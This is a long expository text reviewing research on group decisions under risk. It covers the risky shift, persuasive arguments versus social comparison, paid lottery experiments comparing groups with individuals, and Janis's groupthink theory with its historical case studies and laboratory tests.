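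However, a group whose members admire risk doesn't necessarily take more of it. *Risk as a Value and Risky Shift* (1970) tested the idea on data from two gambling experiments by estimating how much people valued taking a risk apart from the money they might win. People did value risk, but groups did not shift towards it as the hypothesis required. The results on de Gaulle and race relations also show that a taste for risk can't be the general cause of group shifts. Brown's broader claim, that shared values set the direction, has held up better, since a group's initial leaning does predict which way it will move. It doesn't explain what moves the members, which could be hearing arguments or learning where others stand.

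### Arguments or comparison

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that groups shift because their members hear new arguments. Suppose there are ten good reasons for the engineer to leave and five for him to stay, and each member of a group thinks of only a few. Most members will lean towards leaving, because most of the reasons favour it. When they talk, each hears reasons they had not thought of, and most of these also favour leaving, so they lean further. According to this explanation, known as persuasive arguments theory, an argument moves people only if it is both convincing and new to them, so a group whose members already know all the same arguments should hardly shift.

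The rival explanation, social comparison, retains the other half of Brown's idea, that people want to be a little further in the admired direction than the people around them. If so, learning the others' positions should be enough to move them, even if nobody gives a reason.

Myers and colleagues tried to separate the two. They ran ten groups in each of three conditions, using three dilemmas that usually produced risky shifts and three that usually produced cautious ones. In some groups, members stated their answers in turn without discussion. Others discussed the arguments but were told not to reveal their answers, and the rest did both. Everyone then answered again privately. The figures below are chances out of ten.

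| What members shared | Shift towards risk on risky dilemmas | Shift towards caution on cautious dilemmas | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Arguments only | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The combined shift was statistically significant in all three conditions. Arguments alone produced the largest shift, but with so few groups the differences between the conditions could easily be due to chance. Students in the arguments-only groups also learned a little about one another's answers, even though these were kept secret. They guessed them with an average error of 2.11, compared with 0.84 in the groups that had announced their answers and 2.39 for guesses aimed at somebody else.

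Another result from the same experiment is clearer evidence against the comparison explanation. If people move because they find out that they are less bold than they thought, those who most overrated their boldness should move furthest. But after Myers and colleagues controlled for each student's starting answer, the correlation between how much students overrated their boldness and how far they moved was close to zero.

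Burnstein and Vinokur suggested an explanation, based on a 1975 experiment, for why students who heard only the others' answers still shifted slightly. They told participants what other people had chosen in a dilemma, then had some participants write down thoughts about that dilemma and some write about a different one. Only those who had a chance to think about the dilemma shifted. People who learn that several others would accept worse odds seem to ask themselves why, and then come up with the arguments they hadn't heard.

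Evenly divided groups provide a sharper test, because the two theories make opposite predictions about them. If people compare themselves mainly with those on their own side, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If people change their minds because of the arguments they hear, the gap should narrow, because each camp hears new ones. Vinokur and Burnstein created such groups in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, reported in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978). The camps moved a long way towards each other. The groups' averages also became somewhat more extreme, as usual, but this effect was small compared with the convergence. The camps converged less on popular topics, as expected if people had already heard most of the arguments about them. Comparison could also explain the convergence if members were comparing themselves with the whole group.

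Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that people shift because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for polarisation. Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles in 1986 and concluded that both comparison and arguments contribute, and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger.

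People can also talk themselves into a stronger view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Members who repeatedly stated their views became more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and used them as their own.

### When is it right to become more extreme?

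Polarisation can be the correct response to new evidence, though it is often treated as a fault in group thinking. Suppose five investors think a company is as likely to succeed as to fail. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that, taken alone, makes success 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each piece therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together the five multiply them by about 7.6, which makes success about 88% likely. After sharing their evidence at a meeting, all five investors should be far more confident than when they arrived.

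If all five have read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should still be at 60% after the meeting. This is the jury theorem's independence condition again. Proietti's *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* makes a related point with a formal model in which participants who update their beliefs in simple and rational ways can still polarise. The finding by Brauer and colleagues is more worrying, because people in their experiment moved when arguments were repeated, even though repetition adds no evidence. In practice a group probably both shares new evidence and repeats old arguments, and an observer who sees only the shift can't tell how much of it the evidence justified.

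Nobody knows at what odds the engineer should leave his job, so researchers can measure how far a group moved but not whether its decision improved.

### Is there an overall tendency towards risk?

*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (Dodoiu, Leenders and van Dijk, 2016) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence. It combines 126 effects from 33 articles and finds an overall risky shift. Like Anat BarNir's 1998 meta-analysis of group decisions on life dilemmas, it looks for conditions that predict the shift. It finds four: how far members learn one another's preferences, the country's culture, how far the decision affects the people making it, and whether the task itself leans towards risk or caution.

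Dodoiu and colleagues published this as a meeting abstract, which gives neither the size of the overall shift nor the direction in which each condition changes it. The overall figure would mean little without the conditions, because it depends on which dilemmas researchers choose. Most of Wallach and Kogan's original twelve lean towards risk. If researchers had mostly used dilemmas like Roger's, the average could have been a shift towards caution, even if people behaved in groups exactly as they do now.

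### From students' advice to experts' decisions

An obvious objection to these experiments is that bad advice to a fictional engineer has no real consequences. Psychologists tested whether that mattered, with mixed results. Spector, Cohen and Penner (1976), in *The Effects of Real vs. Hypothetical Risk on Group Choice-Shifts*, ran two studies with different tasks and found that real risk made no significant difference to the direction or size of the shift. In Runyan's experiment, groups took about as much risk for a real person as for an imaginary one. In a small experiment, however, 35 students chose how they would actually be graded in their own course, and their groups became more cautious.

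Real stakes could also change how cautious people are before discussion begins. Holt and Laury found that individuals became much more risk averse when large prizes were real. If board members are more cautious than students because their own jobs depend on the outcome, discussion may push them further towards caution by the same process that pushed the students towards risk. The direction of the students' shift would then be a poor guide to the board's.

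The questionnaire also exaggerates how much discussion changes what people would do. Respondents give the lowest odds they would accept, but a committee usually has to say yes or no. *Dichotomous choices on life-dilemma problems, subjective expected utility, and the group shift* compared the two kinds of question and found that discussion moved people's lowest acceptable odds but hardly changed their yes-or-no answers about whether the character should take the risk. A person who lowers their requirement from 5 in 10 to 4 in 10 will give different advice only if they think the true odds lie between the two. They may also change their estimate of the odds. Madaras and Bem noted in 1968 that groups moving towards risk also became more pessimistic about the gamble's chances. Someone who now requires only 4 in 10, but has come to believe the chances are 3 in 10, will turn the gamble down.

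Experts may also disagree about the facts rather than about risk, as the five players did over the sharp move. Dilemmas that ask people to choose the odds at which they would take a risk reveal little about such disagreements.

Persuasive arguments theory suggests how experts would behave, though nobody tested it on experts in these experiments. Specialists with the same training have heard most of the same arguments, so a discussion among them should change few minds. Specialists from different fields, each with evidence the others lack, could move a long way towards or away from the risky option, depending on what they know. Much would also depend on whether they share that evidence. If an engineer notices a crack but keeps quiet because everyone else seems confident, the group hears only the arguments for going ahead.

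## Experiments with real money and shared responsibility

Students who advised the fictional engineer lost nothing if his new firm collapsed. Economists have since compared groups and individuals using gambles for real money, so participants' choices affect what they earn.

### How a paid lottery task works

Most of these experiments use a version of Holt and Laury's menu of paired lotteries. Morone, Temerario and Nemore (2017), in *Individual and group preferences over risk*, gave 300 students in Spain ten pairs. The safe lottery in each pair paid 50 or 40 tokens, and the risky one paid 96.25 or 2.50, with ten tokens worth one euro. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries in a pair and rose by ten percentage points from each pair to the next. Five of the ten pairs appear below.

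| Pair | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of safe lottery | Expected value of risky lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 44 | 40 |
| 5 | 50% | 45 | 49.4 |
| 7 | 70% | 47 | 68.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 96.25 |

Most people start with the safe lottery and switch to the risky one further down the menu. A risk-neutral person switches at pair 5, where the risky lottery first has the higher expected value. In the last pair, the safe lottery pays 50 tokens for certain and the risky one pays 96.25 for certain, so anyone who still picks the safe lottery has probably misunderstood the task.

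Researchers often turn the switching point into a single number, r. They assume that a prize of y tokens gives a person satisfaction of

y^(1 − r)/(1 − r).

An r of zero means a person is risk neutral, a positive r means they are risk averse, and a negative r means they like risk. For someone with an r of 0.5, satisfaction grows with the square root of the prize, so a prize has to be four times as large to feel twice as good. In pair 6, the average square root of the prizes is 6.77 for the safe lottery and 6.52 for the risky one. In pair 7, it is 6.85 for the safe lottery and 7.34 for the risky one. This person therefore switches to the risky lottery at pair 7, as does anyone with an r between 0.41 and 0.68.

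At the end, a ten-sided die picks one pair of lotteries, and the participant plays the one they chose for real money. Since any pair could be picked, people have a reason to take each choice seriously. In the group version, members make the same kind of choices together. Experimenters usually pay each member as much as they would have earned alone, so that sharing the decision doesn't reduce anyone's stake.

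Other experiments use an investment task by the economists Gneezy and Potters. In Nieboer's version (*Risk taking in diverse groups*, 2013), participants received 100 pence in each of nine rounds and chose how much to invest. They had a one-in-three chance of gaining two and a half times their investment, and otherwise lost it. Each penny invested was worth 1.17 pence on average, so a risk-neutral person would have invested everything in every round.

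### Opposite results from similar experiments

Researchers who used these tasks reached opposite conclusions. *Comparing Small‐Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery‐Choice Experiments* (Baker, Laury and Williams, 2008) reported a cautious shift, as did *Group and individual risk preferences* (Masclet, Colombier and colleagues, 2009). Matthias Sutter found a risky shift with the investment task in 2009, and Nieboer replicated the result. *Preferences over Social Risk* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2013) reported no systematic difference. In *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals* (Shupp and Williams, 2008), the direction of the shift depended on how likely the lottery was to pay out.

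| Experiment | Group size and decision rule | Task | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Three, consensus | Lottery menu | No significant difference from separate individuals, but more safe choices than the average of their own members |
| Masclet and colleagues | Three, repeated votes until unanimous | Lottery menu | More safe choices |
| Sutter | Three, consensus | Investment | Invested 55.7%, against 39.4% |
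| Nieboer | Three, consensus | Investment | Invested 47.0%, against 39.7% |
| Harrison and colleagues | Three, majority vote | Lottery menu | Almost identical (r of 0.59, against 0.57) |
| Shupp and Williams | Three, consensus | Naming the most they would pay for a lottery | More cautious when a win was unlikely, less cautious when it was likely |

Group size can't explain the disagreement, because every group had three members. The decision rule doesn't explain it either, since consensus produced shifts in both directions.

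The results differ partly because the tasks reward different things. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2015), in *Risk taking and information aggregation in groups*, point out that several of the results would follow if groups were closer to risk neutrality than individuals. In the investment task, moving closer to neutrality can only mean investing more. On a lottery menu, it means turning down long shots that some individuals take and accepting good bets that some individuals refuse. Baker and colleagues found that groups did both when compared with separate individuals. In the working-paper version of Shupp and Williams's study, *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, groups valued the lotteries most likely to win at about their expected value, while individuals valued them at somewhat less. Even the caution that Masclet and colleagues found may fit, because an earlier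 version of their paper reported it at low chances of winning, where the risky lottery tends to be a bad bet.

Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013), in *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups*, suggested that studies disagree because groups tend to follow their median member, who is more cautious than the average in some lottery tasks and bolder in others. This doesn't explain everything, since groups in their lottery experiment were slightly further from risk neutrality than individuals.

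Morone and colleagues found a shift towards risk that came from vote counting alone. They sorted students' private choices at random into groups of 3, 5, 15 and 25 and counted the votes. The group members never met, so discussion and shared blame can't have caused the shift. The groups of 3 and 5 were no bolder or more cautious than individuals, but risk aversion (r) was 0.12 lower in the groups of 25 (p = 0.028). On average, the students were close to risk neutral but leaned slightly towards risk, and majority voting in large groups amplified that lean. The size of the shift is uncertain because there were only 12 groups of 25.

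### Which members give way

When members meet, whether the group becomes bolder or more cautious can depend on who gives way. In the earlier version of the French study, Masclet, Loheac and colleagues (2004) found that bolder members were more likely to change their votes to match the group, while cautious members kept theirs. People who liked risk were also more willing to decide alone when they had the choice, so a committee of volunteers may lean towards caution before it meets.

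In Ethiopia, by contrast, pairs of farmers invested more in a risky asset than the average of their members' private choices (Melesse, 2023, *From individual decisions to team decisions under risk*). Melesse gave each of 532 farmers about twice the local daily income to divide between cash and the asset, which was equally likely to double or halve in value. They decided alone and then with an anonymous partner, exchanging spoken messages through experimenters. Each pair had up to 14 rounds to agree. About 54% of pairs disagreed over the first proposal, but none needed more than seven rounds. The pairs invested more because the more cautious partner was more willing to concede.

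Money invested in the Ethiopian asset grew by 25% on average, so the bolder farmer could truthfully argue that investing more would pay more on average. On a lottery menu with a low chance of winning, the cautious member can truthfully argue that the safe lottery pays more on average. This difference would explain both results, although the bolder farmers also tended to be better educated, which may have made them more persuasive on any subject.

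A third possible influence is the penalty for failing to agree. In Zhang and Casari's experiment, groups of three made 15 choices between a sure 50 tokens and a chance of 150. They had three attempts to agree on each choice and earned nothing for it if they failed. The groups were slightly closer to risk neutral than individuals, who were risk averse on average. Morone and Temerario (2015), in *Eliciting Preferences Over Risk*, repeated the choices with 100 groups that had no time limit and no such penalty, and found no difference between groups and individuals. They concluded that the threat of earning nothing had pushed cautious members of Zhang and Casari's groups to accept risk.

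That is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not test the penalty themselves. Their groups also talked face to face, while Zhang and Casari's had two minutes of online chat. Nieboer reports that a penalty of zero earnings made little difference to groups in the investment task.

### Groups of men and groups of women

The Kiel canteen experiment by Lima de Miranda and colleagues tested whether a group's make-up affects its shift. The 492 participants formed 164 groups of three, with roughly equal numbers of groups containing zero, one, two and three women. The recruiters arranged this without telling anyone that gender mattered. The groups had no time limit, but all agreed within five minutes. About half the groups met before their members chose privately and the rest met afterwards, but the order made no significant difference. One coin flip determined whether the group's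 choice or the private choice counted, and a second determined the prize.

The lotteries ran from 1, a sure payment, to 6, the riskiest. In private, men chose 3.97 on average and women 3.02. Groups averaged 3.58, which was not significantly different from the 3.48 average of their members' private choices. Groups with a majority of men chose 0.29 of a step riskier than their members' average (p = 0.042), while groups with a majority of women chose 0.07 of a step safer, a difference that could easily be chance.

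The evidence is weaker when groups are compared with their median member. Majority-male groups still took more risk than their median members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a direct test. After adjusting for private choices, however, majority-male groups shifted significantly further towards risk than majority-female ones. About 57% of all groups chose exactly what their median member had chosen, 24% chose something riskier and 18% something safer. Groups that did shift moved about two lotteries up or down, so some shifts were much larger than the small averages suggest.

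A bold leader might account for part of this. Lima de Miranda and colleagues asked people in the groups whose members had first chosen privately whether one person had driven the group's decision. In groups of two men and a woman, nine of the 11 leaders were men, while groups of two women and a man had five leaders of each sex. Leaders in majority-male groups described themselves as more willing to take risks than the other members did. The researchers also compared each group's choice with its leader's private choice, but they had only 39 groups, too few to tell whether following the leader explained the shift.

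Nieboer's investment experiment had a similar result. Groups with more men invested more, and Bougheas and colleagues report that all-male groups invested more than men did alone, while all-female groups invested no more than women did alone. Both this experiment and the one in Kiel used mainly young people who had just met. In Nieboer's experiment, groups invested less with each additional woman, but in Kiel, one more woman made a significant difference only between groups with one woman and groups with two, where the majority changed from men to women.

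### Compromise, credit and blame

In a June 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs examined how two people with different tastes for risk settle on a choice. According to Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, participants first played 120 rounds of a video game alone. They looked for rewards in one of nine boxes, some of which had a predator that might catch them. They then played 60 rounds online with a stranger. Each player predicted the partner's choice and picked a box, and both characters moved to the box halfway between the two picks.

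Under the halfway rule, a player can pick the box they want or pick a more extreme one to offset their partner's choice. Suppose the boxes run from 1, the safest, to 9, the riskiest, and a player who wants box 5 expects their partner to pick 7. Picking 5 would give both players box 6, while picking 3 would give them box 5. If both players try to offset each other every time, they will end up picking boxes 1 and 9, and neither will be able to go any further.

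*Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, the preprint of the study, reports an exploratory experiment with 250 people and a confirmatory one with 514. Players moved towards their partners more than they pulled against them, and how far they moved depended partly on whether their partner did the same. After each round, players judged how responsible each of them was for the result. They claimed more credit for wins than blame for losses, even though they could see what each had picked. The players who showed this bias most strongly compromised least.

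This doesn't show that dodging blame makes people stubborn, because someone who is very sure of their own judgement might both refuse to compromise and blame the partner when things go wrong. The halfway rule also prevented a pair's choice from being bolder or more cautious than both members' picks, so the experiment couldn't detect the kind of group shift that Stoner found. Risk-averse players did score better when they compromised, which suggests that their own picks had been too cautious.

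People also converge when nothing requires them to. In the 2015 experiment by Bougheas and colleagues, each student saw a clue about whether an investment would succeed. After a discussion in groups of three, each student chose an amount to invest on the group's behalf. The software picked one member's choice at random and applied it to all three, so members gained nothing by agreeing. When they could chat freely, most chose the same amount as the rest of their group. About half the students then chose that amount again when deciding for themselves. The others may have agreed for the group's sake, or had second thoughts.

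### Responsibility for other people's money

Sharing a decision could make people less cautious or more cautious. Wallach and colleagues argued that each member can expect less of the blame, which should make risk easier to accept. But each vote also affects other people's earnings, and people may be more careful with those than with their own.

The evidence for the first effect comes mostly from games about selfishness. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes research showing that groups compete harder when a majority vote hides what each member chose. Members evidently behave differently when nobody can trace a decision to them, but the experiments don't show that hidden voting makes them take bigger gambles.

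*Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* describes earlier studies that disagree about whether people take more or less risk for others, and concludes that people choose for others much as they do for themselves. Harrison and colleagues found the same when participants knew nothing about the rest of their group, but participants became significantly more risk averse once they learned the others' risk preferences. In one session of the experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, students seemed to take slightly more risk for the group than for themselves.

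A recent study suggests that responsibility may affect confidence rather than the taste for risk. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) asked around 400 volunteers which of two circles contained more dots, according to the University of Zurich's *Deciding for others makes us less confident*. In some rounds a right answer earned money only for the person answering, and in others for their whole group of four. People were equally accurate in both, but less confident when the group depended on them. The gap remained when they had unlimited time, and even after they learned that their accuracy was the same. Raising the stakes for the individual alone made people slower but not less confident, so the size of the prize doesn't explain the result.

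Participants could sometimes hand the decision to an expert who was right 70% or 90% of the time, and they did so more often when the group's money was at stake. The loss of confidence was enough to explain the increase. This could make a group less accurate, because someone who is right 75% of the time but feels only 65% sure will hand the decision to an expert who is right 70% of the time. The same loss of confidence might lead a committee member who has noticed something important to defer to colleagues who haven't. That would look like caution, even though the member's attitude to risk hasn't changed.

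It is unclear how much of any shift in the lottery experiments comes from responsibility, because the six in the table did not vary how much blame each member would bear. Students who lose a few euros also have much less to fear from their colleagues than a loan officer or company director does.

### Do groups make fewer mistakes?

Some choices between lotteries are mistakes whatever a person's taste for risk. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, offered students pairs of lotteries that depended on the roll of a 20-sided die. In one pair, lottery A paid €35 on four sides, €30 on one, €5 on three and nothing on the other twelve. Lottery B paid €35 on five sides, €10 on two, €5 on one and nothing on the other twelve. B is A with one prize raised from €30 to €35 and two raised from €5 to €10. Economists say that B dominates A,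 and anyone who prefers more money to less should choose B. But A can look better at a glance, because its prizes are €35, €30 and €5, while B's are €35, €10 and €5.

The 156 students chose alone, then in groups of three, and then alone again, with new lotteries each time. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous, while a control group chose alone throughout. To separate the effects of discussion and voting, the researchers calculated what each group would have chosen by only counting its members' first private choices. The table shows how often each method picked the better lottery.

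| | Alone, first round | Counting first-round votes | Second round | Alone, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority groups | 42.9% | 41.9% | 63.8% (as a group) | 62.2% |
| Unanimous groups | 31.5% | 22.2% | 48.9% (as a group) | 50.4% |
| Control | 42.6% | 33.8% | 48.7% (still alone) | 55.9% |

Most students were wrong to begin with, so voting without discussion would have made the choices worse, as the jury theorem predicts. After discussion, groups chose better than their members had alone, and the improvement persisted when members chose alone again. Some of the improvement came from practice, since the control group improved too. The rest came from the nearly 40% of groups in which somebody explained why one lottery was better. The other groups did no better than students working alone.

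Discussion hardly helped when no such argument was available. The same students faced pairs of choices adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. In one pair, they first chose between a sure €18 and a good chance of €24.50. They then chose again with the chance of winning each amount divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, anyone who chooses the €18 option the first time should do so again. Many people switch to the €24.50 option instead.

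A vote can make a group switch even if most of its members don't. Suppose one member takes the safe option both times, another takes the risky option both times, and the third switches from safe to risky. The safe option wins the first vote by two to one and the risky option wins the second, so the group is inconsistent even though only one member is. In the experiment, majority groups switched in this way 56.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for their members choosing alone beforehand. When members chose alone again, they switched 43.0% of the time, as one would expect if the votes had caused the inconsistency without changing anyone's mind. The groups also took more risk than individuals in these choices, and most of that difference also came from vote counting.

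Voting can also remove mistakes. In Morone and colleagues' experiment, 10% of the students switched back and forth several times on the lottery menu, which is hard to reconcile with any stable taste for risk. Only 6% of the simulated groups of three did so, and none of the groups of 15 or 25 did, because a few people's erratic choices rarely decided a large vote.

### Rational groups and interest-rate committees

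Kugler and colleagues reviewed 25 years of such research and found that groups usually do better than individuals when a task has an answer that members can recognise as correct once somebody says it. They cite an experiment by Charness, Karni and Levin in which groups chose fewer dominated lotteries and made fewer mistakes in updating on evidence, and larger groups made fewer errors. In another experiment, by Rockenbach and colleagues, teams earned more expected value than individuals while running less total risk. This is better than a shift towards either risk or caution, which normally means accepting more risk to gain expected value or giving up expected value to reduce risk.

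Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested the common belief that committees are slow as well as cautious. They had students set interest rates in a simulated economy, where random fluctuations made it hard to tell when conditions had really changed. Students who acted too soon might be responding to noise, but waiting for certainty meant responding too late. Kugler and colleagues report that groups made better decisions than individuals, and made them at least as quickly. But the task had a correct answer, as Bougheas and colleagues note, and the students' scores defined success. Real central bankers may also disagree about how much unemployment to accept in return for lower inflation.

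In games between two sides, Kugler and colleagues found quite consistent evidence that groups act more like the rational player of game theory, who calculates correctly and cares only about their own payoff. This can be a disadvantage in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both betray than if both cooperate. Groups betray more often than individuals. Ambrus and colleagues found a milder version of this behavior in a game where two players each have ten tokens and any token given away triples in value. If both give everything, each ends up with 30 tokens; if neither gives anything, each keeps ten. Groups that had received a gift returned less than their members would have returned on average, mainly because the median member was less generous than the average.

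Groups also make some mistakes more often than individuals. Kugler and colleagues describe a hiring experiment in which adding an inferior third candidate should not have affected the choice between the other two, but it influenced groups more than individuals. In another experiment, Glen Whyte asked people whether to put more money into a failing project on which a lot had already been spent. More money might have rescued the project but would probably have increased the losses, and groups were more likely than individuals to continue funding it.

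## Groupthink: case histories and laboratory tests

Groups in Glen Whyte's experiment often kept funding a failing project. The psychologist Irving Janis had seen something similar in the records of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers. In the autumn of 1964, some of them predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. Somebody asked what would happen if it didn't, and was told that another four weeks would certainly be enough. After each later setback, the advisers agreed that slightly more force would work. In 1971, Janis proposed the theory of groupthink to explain how intelligent people could make such decisions together.

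### Janis's chain of causes

In *Groupthink*, Janis explained a close-knit group's excessive desire for agreement as part of a chain in which certain conditions produce a set of symptoms, the symptoms lead to poor deliberation, and poor deliberation makes a bad decision likely.

*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), a critical article, describes the conditions that lead to groupthink. The main one is cohesion, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. Members may also have similar backgrounds, little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option and no methodical way of comparing it with others. Stress increases the risk, especially when the group faces a serious threat and has little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan.

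Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, and think of their opponents as evil, weak or stupid. They press doubters to fall into line, keep their own doubts quiet and mistake silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards", who shield the leader and the group from unwelcome information.

Such a group considers few options, often only two. It doesn't reconsider its first choice when new risks emerge, consults few experts, pays most attention to facts that support its plan, and makes no backup plan.

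### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles, trained by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had wrongly accepted that the American role would stay secret, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, and that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army. Janis put much of the blame on faulty intelligence, but he also found that none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about their assumptions concerning Castro's forces.

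Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly in a memorandum to the president and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, but then said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push the matter, because the president had made up his mind. Rusk knew that three officials outside the group objected strongly, but didn't tell the group.

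Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else. But he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately, and didn't ask whether anybody shared it. At the most important meeting he asked members in turn for their votes and left out Schlesinger. The members believed they agreed, although Kennedy, Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had very different ideas of what the plan involved.

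In October 1962, largely the same people had to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. They chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis credited changes Kennedy had made to how the group worked. Janis drew much of his advice from this case and the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. He advised leaders to hold back their own preferences, ask everyone to voice doubts, bring in outsiders and sometimes split the group in two.

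The comparison is appealing because the members barely changed, so a difference in talent can't explain the different results. However, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a later analysis by Clark McCauley that divides the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then carefully considered what form it should take. Janis's best example of good deliberation may therefore have begun with a hasty agreement, even though it ended well.

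### Reckless groups and passive ones

Most of the failures Janis attributed to groupthink were reckless ventures, though the word can suggest timid, conventional committees. He wrote that the illusion of invulnerability makes members "willing to take extraordinary risks". President Truman's advisers sent troops into North Korea, Johnson's escalated the war in Vietnam, and Nixon's covered up the Watergate burglary. In each case, listening to doubters would probably have made the group more cautious.

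Pearl Harbor was a failure to act. In 1941 Admiral Kimmel's group in Hawaii concentrated on training, despite repeated warnings of a Japanese attack. When his intelligence chief reported losing radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be sailing round the nearest headland. The carriers were on their way to attack him. Researchers later classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink too. Members of such groups agree on whatever the group or its leader already favours, whether that is an invasion or doing nothing.

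The political scientist Paul 't Hart distinguished collective overoptimism, in which a group sees a chance of great success and ignores the risks, from collective avoidance, in which it fears failure and shuts out the evidence. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) attributes both the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Watergate cover-up to a "runaway norm", a shared attitude that escalated within the group. This escalation resembles group polarisation.

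Whyte's explanation draws on prospect theory, according to which people gamble more readily when every option looks like a loss. Johnson's advisers may have escalated because withdrawing meant accepting a certain defeat, while more bombing offered some chance of avoiding one. This explanation does not require suppressed dissent, and if it is right, a frank discussion might not have stopped them.

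### Cases chosen for their bad endings

Philip Tetlock tested part of the theory in 1979 by coding public statements from five of Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about their own side than leaders in the successful cases. Contrary to the theory, they weren't more negative about their opponents.

In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues studied historical accounts of ten cases. For each account, they ranked a standard set of descriptions by how well each fitted the group, then compared the ranking with that of an ideal case of groupthink. The results matched Janis's classification of his seven cases. A statistical model linked poor organisation and procedures strongly to the search for agreement, the search for agreement to the symptoms, and the symptoms to poor deliberation. The links from cohesion and stressful circumstances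 were weak. Ten cases are very few for such a model, and a historian who portrays a group as complacent may also portray its deliberations as careless.

Case histories chosen for their bad outcomes also can't show how often groups fail, or whether groupthink makes failure more likely. Suppose that groups that suppress doubts make 800 of 1,000 government decisions, and that one decision in ten fails either way. A historian who studies the 100 failures will find suppressed doubts in about 80 of them. Because the historian doesn't see the 720 successes that followed the same behaviour, suppressing doubts will look like the cause of the failures, although it made no difference. Hindsight makes this worse. After the invasion had failed, Schlesinger published an account of reproaching himself for his silence. If the invasion had succeeded, he might have remembered his doubts as a mistake.

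Janis's defenders can reply that he included two successes and wanted the cases to suggest hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. In a broader study in 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth examined 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, scoring the deliberation and the outcome separately. The more defects they found in the deliberation, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests and the more conflict tended to follow. This is better evidence for the last step in the chain, from poor deliberation to bad outcomes, because the sample wasn't confined to disasters. It doesn't show that cohesion or a wish for agreement caused the defects, and the scores depended on historical records, whose writers may have been influenced by knowing how each crisis ended.

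Careful deliberation doesn't guarantee success either. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, cite two cases that had embarrassing results even though Tetlock and colleagues found more vigilance than groupthink in them: the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodia had seized, and the failed 1980 attempt to free American hostages in Iran.

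### What the experiments found

Among the causes of groupthink Janis proposed, directive leadership has the most consistent support in the laboratory. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some leaders of four-person groups to be directive and others to encourage participation. The groups then discussed a school in crisis. Those with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts they had. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's. In her study, groups of students who had worked together for 15 weeks shared more information than groups of strangers, the opposite of what Janis expected.

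Predictably, leaders who restrict discussion get less of it. Janis also predicted worse decisions, but experimenters have seldom found them. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues came closest in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. They asked 60 groups of three students to solve a problem about an assembly line where work piled up at an ageing employee's station. Removing him, the obvious answer, scored 3 out of 7, while rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

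To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups a name and had them list what they had in common, while other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they told some groups that they would be filmed and that training classes would use the recordings of groups that worked badly. The average scores were as follows.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
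| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesion and threat together led to poor decisions, as Janis predicted, but groups with neither did just as badly. Contrary to his theory, members of cohesive groups also reported censoring themselves less. But they rated the risk of their solutions lower, at 2.20 out of 7 compared with 3.02 in the other groups. This fits the illusion of invulnerability, and could lead a group to take a gamble without realising it.

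Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data suggested that cohesion might harm decisions in large groups held together by personal liking, but not where members shared a commitment to the task.

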